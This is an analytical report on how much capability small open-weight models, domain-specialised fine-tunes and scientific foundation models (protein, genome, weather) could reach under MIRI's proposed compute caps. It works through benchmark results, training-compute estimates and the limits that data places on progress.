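The smaller Qwen3.5 fixes software about as well as the larger one but does much worse on Terminal-Bench and factual knowledge. Other developers' models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling Small scores higher than the larger Inkling on GPQA Diamond, by 89% to 87%, but lower on agent tasks and factual knowledge. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, comes within about two points of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Muse Glimmer scores 51.7% and Opus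 4.6 scores 78.2%, in Alibaba's tests as reported in DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*.

The weakness on agent tasks may be due more to post-training than to size. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which came out about two months after the Qwen3.5 models, has only 3 billion active parameters but scores 51.5% on Terminal-Bench, almost as high as the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.5 27B also beats GPT-5 at medium effort on Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks, by 55 to 46.

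The gap in knowledge looks more likely to last. GPT-5 scores −10 on AA-Omniscience, far above Qwen3.5 27B at −42 and Google's Gemma 4 31B at −45, although the three models have about the same overall score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to parameter count, since a model with more parameters can store more facts. A search tool can partly make up for missing knowledge when the facts are on the web or in a company's files.

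A FLOP cap doesn't directly limit how many facts a model can store, however, because a sparse model can have many parameters and still be trained under the cap. Alibaba could train a model the size of Qwen3.5 397B-A17B on almost 10 trillion tokens under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Poor factual knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to run a model on a laptop than for someone who has to train under the cap but has a data centre to run the result.

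Small differences in accuracy also matter more when a model has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose a job consists of four tasks as hard as those in SWE-bench Verified, and a single failure ruins it. If the failures were independent, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B would complete 0.734⁴ ≈ 29% of these jobs and Claude Opus 4.5 would complete 0.809⁴ ≈ 43%. The gap would grow from 7.5 points on one task to 14 points on the whole job. The same calculation applies when one task must be done correctly four times. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so both success rates would be higher and the gap between them probably smaller.

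Developers' own results probably overstate how capable the small models are. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8 27B scores 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it ran its own model in one test set-up and took the Claude score from Anthropic's published results. Alibaba Cloud also says it corrected some faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks before testing the previous version of Qwen.

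Independent tests can mislead too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight model Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. They also note that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble them.

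### Longer reasoning

A small model can close part of the gap with larger models by using more inference compute, which a training cap does not limit. The model can use the extra compute to work through intermediate steps, check them and try another approach if the first fails.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists results for the same model at four levels of reasoning effort. These results are from a newer and much harder version of the Intelligence Index, so they are not comparable with the score of 52 from August.

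| Reasoning effort | Score | Minutes per task | Points gained per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.3 | – |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 | 0.6 |
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Reasoning doubles the score, but more than half of the gain comes from the first step up, and each later minute adds less. The April results are similar. Qwen3.5 27B rose from 37 to 42 by writing four times as many tokens, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 32 to 39 by writing 5.5 times as many. Returns diminish at different rates on different scales. On the Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B gains about 3.4 points per extra minute in the first step and about 1.7 points per extra minute in each of the next two.

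The Progress Index also gives a rough idea of how much training compute reasoning can replace. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B with reasoning scores 261, about the same as Qwen3.8 27B without it (262). If Alibaba trained both on the same number of tokens, Qwen3.8 27B took nine times as much compute to train. Qwen3.8 is newer and probably benefits from better methods, so the comparison is imperfect.

Artificial Analysis concludes that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters cannot close the gap in factual knowledge through reasoning effort alone. Although a model can work out a sum it has never seen, no amount of reasoning will give it the birthplace of an obscure chemist if it never learned it.

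Long reasoning also reduces the small model's main advantage over a frozen frontier model, its lower price. At the highest setting, Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.53 per task on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis considers it particularly expensive for an open-weight model of its size. The programmer Simon Willison ran it on his own computers and titled his post *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026). A developer writing at Pedal Assist Coding got good results from Qwen3.8 on a desktop Mac, but some work took 15 to 20 times as long as with Claude Sonnet.

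Frozen frontier models can also reason for longer, but they use more compute per token. A model with 3 billion active parameters can write about twelve tokens with the compute that DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, uses to write one. Extra reasoning can therefore let a small model do a task it can already nearly do with less compute than a frontier model would use, but it gives the small model no special advantage on tasks that are hard for both.

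### What the compute totals leave out

A model that runs on one graphics card can still have taken a lot of compute to train if its developer used an enormous amount of text. According to Epoch AI, recent open-weight models use roughly 400 tokens of training data per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. At 400 tokens per parameter, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a conventional model of about 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, compared with 91 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

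Many of the models in the gaming-card study would have been illegal under MIRI's cap. Gemma 3 27B took 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Qwen3 32B took 7.1 × 10²⁴. Even an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ if trained on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 27B on that much text, the training used almost six times the cap.

Sparse models can exceed the cap as well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token (OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card) and runs on a single H100 (Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI nevertheless puts its training compute at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as pre-training it on 160 trillion tokens would take. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B would not fit under the cap either if Alibaba trained it that heavily.

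The lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore better supported for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP than for one of 10²⁴, though it may still hold approximately at 10²⁴. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, the small model that led on two of the study's four measures, is an updated version of a model trained with only 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Distillation causes a different problem, because a student model's training compute total does not include the compute used to train its teacher. DeepSeek further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, and the student's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 47 to 62. Training the original Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training R1 took about the same amount, so counting the teacher would roughly double the total.

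For a very small student model, generating the training data can take more compute than training on it. If a teacher model with 37 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens for a student with 3 billion, the teacher uses about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP to generate them and the student uses 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on them.

Training on data from other models is common enough to affect comparisons between companies. Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A small model's score can therefore reflect far more compute than its developer used. The score would not be misleading at the start of a pause, when developers could still use the frozen models as teachers, but it does not show what developers could have achieved with 10²⁴ FLOP and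 no stronger model to learn from.

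## How much can be gained by specialising existing models?

Further training can make a small open-weight model as good as the best general models in one field, sometimes with very little compute. Results vary widely between fields. Specialised models have matched the best general models in materials science and come close in coding, but they still trail them in medicine. Where specialisation works, it often gives users a lower price rather than an ability that no frontier model has.

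### Ways to adapt a model

In continued pre-training, a developer trains a finished model further on next-token prediction, using text from one field, such as materials science papers. This is the usual way to add knowledge, and it takes the same 6 FLOP per active parameter per token as ordinary pre-training.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same compute per token but usually needs far fewer tokens. The model trains on tasks paired with good answers and mainly learns how to do the work: what format to use, which labels exist, and when to decline.

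A low-rank adapter reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning much more than it reduces the compute. The developer freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Suppose one layer contains a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, about 17 million in all. A rank-16 adapter expresses the change to that grid as the product of two smaller grids, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, so the developer trains only about 131,000 numbers. Training still involves a forward and backward pass through the whole model for every token, so compute falls only by about a third, to 4 FLOP per parameter per token. A company can also keep one base model loaded and switch adapters for different tasks.

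Reinforcement learning suits work that software can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task. One attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and each token requires about ten FLOP per parameter.

### What 10²³ FLOP would cover

MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion tokens, or about 680 billion with a low-rank adapter. For reinforcement learning, the limit would allow about 270 billion tokens, enough for 16 attempts at each of a million problems if each attempt takes 16,000 tokens.

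The table compares the limit with an illustrative company fine-tune and four real training efforts.

| Training | Active parameters | Amount | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's documents, on DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| Materials science, continued pre-training | 3 billion | 11 billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| Indian languages, continued pre-training | 3.3 billion | 974 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | 19% |
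| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 37 billion | 100,000 chip-hours | 2–7 × 10²² | 20–70% |
| Composer 2.5 (coding), all added training | 32 billion | not published | about 3 × 10²⁵ | about 300 times |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the chip-hours used for R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1. Converting these to FLOP relies on Epoch AI's assumption that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed. On this estimate, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have fitted within the limit, although MIRI's rounded totals for V3 and R1 suggest that the full process of turning V3 into R1 would not.

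Newer reasoning models would exceed the compute cap. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ten times R1-Zero's compute would be roughly 2 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Composer figure is a rough estimate. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the model's compute went into further training of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

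If the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train that base made up the other 15%, the added training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true figure could be several times lower if Cursor was counting chip-hours. It would still be dozens of times the limit.

### Coding

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, has published the most detailed account of specialising a large model, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's researchers continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training on mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, giving the model the same tools it would have in the product.

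Cursor tested Composer 2 on CursorBench, which draws its tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests. Composer 2 scored 61.3%, up from 36.0% for its base model, Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%.

Cursor later published results on a revised version of the test, with the average cost of a task at each model's list prices:

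| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Composer 2.5 scored within about a point of GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost. If a pause had frozen the frontier at GPT-5.5, nearly all of Composer 2.5's added value would come from saving $3.82 per task. Part of that saving reflects Cursor's pricing, since Composer 2.5 costs less per task than Kimi K2.5 even though it uses more tokens.

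CursorBench also favours a model trained with Cursor's tools. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's set-up but 73.0% in its own developer's tests, so the gain may be as large as 8.6 percentage points or as small as 0.7. For Composer 2.5, there is also evidence from outside Cursor, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

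### Materials science

A much cheaper project also reached the frontier. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 330 multiple-choice problems based on real materials research, in which a model must predict an experiment's outcome or draw a conclusion from its data. The team adapted Qwen3.5 35B-A3B with continued pre-training on about 2 million papers, followed by supervised fine-tuning and a form of distillation. The model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

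At MIRI's price of a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, the continued pre-training would have cost about $200. Preparing the data and paying the researchers presumably cost far more.

The adapted model also improved by 8.6 and 14.0 points on two public materials tests, and its average on six general tests did not fall. But some of its gain on FrontierMat may come from more cautious answering rather than better knowledge of materials science. Most problems have several correct options, and choosing a single wrong one reduces the score for that problem to zero. Four of the five general models chose all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35–49% of these problems, while the adapted model did so on 5%.

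The test also allowed no tools. A laboratory could let a frozen frontier model search the same 2 million papers, which might put the model ahead again.

### Medicine

Medical models usually beat the general models they started from, but not frontier models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, which measures how well each model did against the others. The table gives results for the tasks with checkable answers.

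| Medical model | Win rate | General model it was compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Gemini 3 Pro led with 0.663. Baichuan-M3 did better on open-ended questions, where it beat Qwen3 by 0.568 to 0.516, but GPT-5.2 scored 0.639. Specialisation did not guarantee a lower price either. GPT-5.1 was the cheapest closed model, and the best open-weight model cost more per query than the cheapest closed ones.

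The benefit may shrink as the base model improves. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that MedGemma beat Gemma in most specialties at 4 billion parameters, but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology at 27 billion. Specialised models can still lead in particular areas. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64.1% on heart and lung cases, compared with 60.0% for closed general models.

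Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a medical version of the same model on two tests of medical vocabulary. The medical version did worse on both and was more overconfident.

Some of the gain doesn't require training. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) tested a method that steers general models while they run, and it closed much of their gap with medical models. Developers could use such methods even without sub-cap training, so this part of the gain does not count towards the value of that training.

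### Less-resourced languages

Training can fix one problem that prompting cannot. Many models split Indian scripts into small fragments, so a sentence takes more tokens and costs more to process than the same sentence in English. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary of an open-weight Nvidia model, which cut the average tokens per word across eight languages from 3.5 to 2.2. They then trained the model further on English and Indian-language text.

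Compared with the model it was trained from, the released model gained 5.2 points on a set of Indian-language tests and lost 1.7 in English. This comparison does not show that it beats a frontier model in Hindi or Tamil.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics and science but unexpectedly made it answer in English more often, because the rewards did not require it to use the user's language. On questions that asked it to find an answer in an Indian-language text, the share it answered in English rose from 9% to 92%. An unreleased version with a reward for using the right language corrected this and gained 14.6 points on the Indian-language tests, but lost 5.4 points in English.

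Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of results for German medicine in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. After adaptation, their 7-billion-parameter models won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general 24-billion-parameter model as they had before, but they became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

### Narrow, repetitive tasks

Specialised models have their largest leads over frontier models on simple tasks with fixed rules. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, or identifying how the people, places or organisations in a text are connected. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.844 on seven tests, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model got two worked examples with each question and the frontier models got none, but a version of the small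 model without examples still scored 0.821.

Much of the benefit of specialising a model can come from training it on an organisation's own conventions. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on sorting documents into 51 subcategories. The fine-tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real data. GPT-5 sometimes invented subcategories, though software that accepts only valid labels would prevent that mistake without any training.

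Whether a specialised small model beats a frontier model can depend on which frontier model it is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with a low-rank adapter scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, just above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

There may be many more tasks like these. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) reports that several companies building AI agents have asked for small, fast models for repetitive steps. Lambert thinks that most mathematics and biology models are not specialised enough, and that developers lack good methods for adapting models to tasks outside academic benchmarks.

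### Does the next general model overtake?

A common objection to specialisation is that the next general model soon does the same work better. The best-known example is the 50-billion-parameter model described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). Bloomberg, a financial data company, trained it on general text mixed with financial documents collected over forty years, and reported that it far outperformed existing models on financial tasks. Within two months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better on most of the tasks both models were tested on.

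Composer 2.5 also fell behind quickly. It was nearly level with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Claude Fable 5 beat it by almost ten points. On the harder CursorBench 3.2, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% at $0.44 per task. By August, four newer models scored between 67% and 71%, though they cost more, at $2.81 to $17.32 per task, according to figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

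During a pause, no larger general model would arrive to overtake specialised models, so it seems they would keep their lead for longer, although nobody has observed such a situation. A longer lead would make more projects worthwhile. For example, a specialised model that cost $300,000 to develop and saved its users $200,000 a year would lose money if a general model replaced it after one year, but would pay for itself if it lasted two.

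Smaller general models could still overtake Baichuan-M2. Warner and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B-A3B, which MIRI's cap would have allowed, narrowly beat it on checkable medical tasks, by 0.559 to 0.552.

Developers could also keep improving specialised models without a new base model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, and the score on CursorBench 3.1 rose from 52.2% to 63.2% from one to the other. But Cursor used far more compute than MIRI's draft would allow, and it is now training a larger model from scratch.

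Returns from further training also diminish. Khatri and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve:

*gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)*

C is the compute used, M is the compute that delivers half of the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times M delivers 91% of the maximum gain, and a hundred times M delivers 99%. Better methods and larger models can raise the maximum. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the eventual success rate on mathematics problems from 52% to 61%.

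Continued pre-training has a similar limitation. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found diminishing returns when models already trained on a great deal of data were trained further. Many recent open-weight models fit that description.

### Who can specialise which models?

Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, subject to its licence. Closed models can be fine-tuned only on their owners' terms, and OpenAI is withdrawing the option. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that OpenAI's fine-tuning platform no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the underlying models, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding access to reinforcement fine-tuning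 for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model.

Developers who don't own a closed model would mostly have to start from open-weight models, which Lambert estimates are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. A pause would preserve that gap unless the owners of closed models released them or let others fine-tune them. They might have more reason to allow fine-tuning during a pause, when they could no longer sell a better general model.

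MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train a frontier model with 200 billion active parameters on about 83 billion more tokens, more than seven times the number Chen and colleagues used for materials science. Specialising frontier models could produce abilities that no existing model has, but the medical results suggest the gains might be smaller than for weaker models.

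## Do scientific models need more compute than a cap allows?

Most scientific models need far less compute than MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Two of the largest biology models used more. The protein model ESM3 exceeded the cap by about 7%, and the genome model Evo 2 used just over twice the cap. In most fields, a shortage of data and laboratory measurements limits models more than compute does.

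### Training compute by field

A scientific foundation model is a large model that researchers train on data such as protein sequences or weather records and then reuse for many tasks. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The few with compute estimates were trained with between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest of these used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier general-purpose models. Villalobos and Atanasov, writing for Epoch AI, found that biology models scaled up rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and much more slowly afterwards.

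The largest biology models are language models of proteins or DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in that string, much as a chat model learns to predict text. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters, also learns to predict hidden parts of a protein's structure and function.

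Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, predicts the next letter of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the largest version, with 40.3 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). That took about 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Models that predict one particular property need less training compute than more general models. The top protein language models use about ten times as much as specialised models such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI.

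Each row of the table lists models that fit under that cap but not under the one above it.

| Cap (FLOP) | Proteins | Genomes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | ESM2 650M (4 × 10²¹) | Evo 2 1B (7 × 10²¹) | GenCast (2 × 10²¹); Aurora (5 × 10²¹) |
| 10²³ | ESMC 300M (1.3 × 10²²); ESMC 600M (2.2 × 10²²); AlphaFold 3 (4 × 10²²) | Evo 1 (1.3 × 10²²); Evo 2 7B (9 × 10²²) | – |
| 10²⁴ | ESMC 6B (2.4 × 10²³); ProGen3 46B (at most 4 × 10²³); xTrimo 100B (6 × 10²³) | – | – |
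| 10²⁵ | ESM3 98B (1.07 × 10²⁴) | Evo 2 40B (2.25 × 10²⁴) | – |

Brixi and colleagues give the figures for ESM3, xTrimo, Evo 1 and the largest Evo 2. The ESMC figures come from Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. The figures for ESM2, the smaller Evo 2 models and ProGen3 come from the formula C ≈ 6NT. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3 as a sparse model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The ProGen3 figure is an upper limit because it counts all 46 billion parameters, not only the active ones. The figures for AlphaFold 3 and the weather models are rough estimates from the chips and training time their developers reported, assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak speed.

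EvolutionaryScale could have kept ESM3 within MIRI's cap by ending its training about 7% sooner. Arc Institute would have had to stop training the largest Evo 2 model after 4.1 trillion letters, less than halfway through. It trained the model partly in 8-bit arithmetic, but those operations count in full under MIRI's rule. But a smaller model might have done just as well. The project's documentation, *Evo 2*, lists a later version with 20 billion parameters that performs as well as the original at twice the speed. Under the cap, a developer could train a new model of that size on 8.3 trillion letters.

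The rules for smaller runs would affect more projects than the cap itself. Under MIRI's draft, every model in the second and third rows would need advance approval and could use only methods on an approved list. This could cause problems for scientific models, which often have unusual designs. Evo 2, for example, uses a new architecture that processes very long stretches of DNA up to three times as fast as the standard one.

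Many research groups would also run out of money before they reached the cap. Universities build most biology models, and Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, several times MIRI's estimate.

### Weather, materials and molecular simulation

Weather models use much less compute than MIRI's cap would allow. Google DeepMind trained GenCast, which forecasts up to 15 days ahead, on 32 of its own chips in about five days. Microsoft pre-trained Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips in about two and a half weeks. The cap would allow a run with about 200 times as much compute as Aurora's.

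More compute improves weather forecasts, but slowly. Microsoft found that making its Aurora model ten times as large lowered its error by only about 6%. The historical record is also limited. Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, and nobody can go back and take more measurements. However, developers can add simulated weather to the training data, as Microsoft did for Aurora.

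In materials science and chemistry, models predict the forces between atoms so that researchers can simulate a molecule or crystal without solving the equations of quantum mechanics at every step. Meta trained its UMA model on about half a billion atomic structures. The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Meta's researchers found that accuracy improved predictably when they increased model size and the amount of data together.

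That data comes from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, which can need more compute than training the model. OMol25, one of the datasets used for UMA, took about 6 billion processor-core hours to produce. If each core performed 10 billion operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. These calculations do not adjust a model's parameters, so they would not count towards MIRI's cap.

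### When larger protein models get worse

More compute can make a protein model worse at some tasks. One common task is predicting whether a mutation will damage a protein, which helps doctors judge whether a patient's genetic variant causes disease. The standard benchmark, ProteinGym, compares models' predictions with laboratory measurements of many mutations.

In 2025 Pascal Notin argued that protein language models had hit a "scaling wall" on this benchmark. As Rogozhnikov (2026) summarises the argument, performance levels off above 1 billion parameters and declines above 5 billion. Rogozhnikov adds that models released since have not changed this conclusion.

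Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the same pattern in three families of models:

| Family | Sizes that did better | Larger sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million, 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

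Their explanation starts from the way researchers turn a language model into a predictor of mutations. They compare the probability that the model assigns to the mutated protein with the probability it assigns to the original:

*score = log p(mutated protein) − log p(original protein)*

A score near zero predicts a harmless mutation, and a very negative score predicts a harmful one. Larger models tend to assign more probability to the original protein, which leaves less for the alternatives.

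Suppose a medium-sized model gives the original amino acid at one position a probability of 0.3, a harmless substitute 0.1 and a harmful substitute 0.01. With natural logarithms, the two mutations get clearly different scores of −1.1 and −3.4. If a larger model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.99 and the same substitutes 0.0006 and 0.0005, the scores are −7.4 and −7.6. Both mutations now look very harmful, and the gap between them is small enough to be noise.

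Hou and colleagues found this effect in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent tumours. In laboratory experiments, about 20% of mutations to PTEN were harmful. Predictions from the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters correlated at 0.55 with the mutations' effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion. Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when a model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. For proteins in that range, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well.

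The decline may therefore come more from the scoring method than from any loss of knowledge in larger models. ProGen3 gives some support to this view. Rogozhnikov reports that its performance often peaks at about 3 billion parameters, but usually keeps improving with size if developers train the model further on the task. Carlin also objects to judging models by ProteinGym's average score, because it combines very different measurements, from binding strength to growth rate. A larger model could improve on some of them while its average falls.

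Even so, a larger general training run is currently a poor way to improve these predictions. The largest Evo 2 ranks near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard, although it used more than 500 times the compute of the 650-million-parameter ESM2. Evo 2 is more useful for DNA that does not code for proteins, where protein models cannot help. Brixi and colleagues report that it predicts which mutations in this DNA cause disease better than other models do.

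### Where scale still helps

Larger models are better at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMC, a family of protein language models, captures predictably more information about structure as training compute increases. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* describes the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute improves the predicted structures by about the same amount. A cap could limit this progress fairly soon. The largest ESMC model took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a developer could increase its compute only about fourfold before reaching MIRI's cap.

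A model that fits under the cap can already do a lot. Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation that acquired EvolutionaryScale, built its protein structure predictor ESMFold2 on the largest ESMC model, a language model trained with less than a quarter of ESM3's compute.

Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36–88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-based designs. Finding a candidate for preclinical testing usually takes three to four years, and Biohub says that ESMFold2 can cut much of the initial search to days. Any resulting drug would still need animal studies and clinical trials.

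The gain over existing models is smaller. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2 correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 53% of test cases, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. If a pause had begun after AlphaFold 3 but before ESMFold2, training below the cap would have added those six percentage points and whatever researchers gained from a faster, openly available model.

Scale also helps with some kinds of protein design. EvolutionaryScale tested ESM3 models of different sizes on designing proteins that bring amino acids from distant parts of the chain close together in exact positions. The larger models solved harder versions of this problem, and their advantage grew after further training on feedback about their own designs.

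Brixi and colleagues found that the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model, was more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter version to deletions in certain genes that regulate other genes. The larger version was also better at predicting how quickly messenger RNA breaks down.

Researchers can get some of these benefits from inference compute instead. ESMFold2's predictions improve when it generates up to 1,000 candidate structures and selects the best. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA in short pieces, generating many options for each piece and keeping those that other models rated highest. The designs improved steadily as the number of options grew.

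### Data, experiments and built-in knowledge

Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. Biologists have determined only about 200,000 protein structures by experiment, and each one can take months of work. EvolutionaryScale therefore added hundreds of millions of predicted structures and functions to ESM3's training data. According to Latent Space's *ESM*, Biohub also used structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which makes its newer system partly a distillation of AlphaFold. During a pause, developers could keep using existing models to produce training data, though models trained on that data would inherit some of the existing models' mistakes.

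Antibodies are an even clearer case of too little data. The part of an antibody that recognises its target is made of two different protein chains, and most sequencing methods do not record which two belong together. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* reports training 15 models, five sizes on each of three amounts of data. It concludes that lack of data was the main limitation, and that matching the 650-million-parameter ESM2 would take about 5.5 million paired sequences.

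Collecting more sequences does not always help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) uses the ProteinGym benchmark to test models trained on the protein sequences available in successive years. Rogozhnikov notes that adding newer sequences sometimes made predictions worse. For one family of proteins, a set of laboratory measurements improved predictions as much as a decade of newly collected sequences did. A government that wanted better protein models during a pause might therefore achieve more by paying for experiments than by raising the cap.

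Some models make up for a lack of data with built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 2 lines up related proteins from many species and looks for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, because such pairs are often close in the folded protein. A model that starts with this information has less to learn. According to Rogozhnikov, even simple methods that combine such alignments with known structures beat language models with billions of parameters on the ProteinGym benchmark. ProSST, which led the leaderboard, also uses protein structures and performs best at about 110 million parameters.

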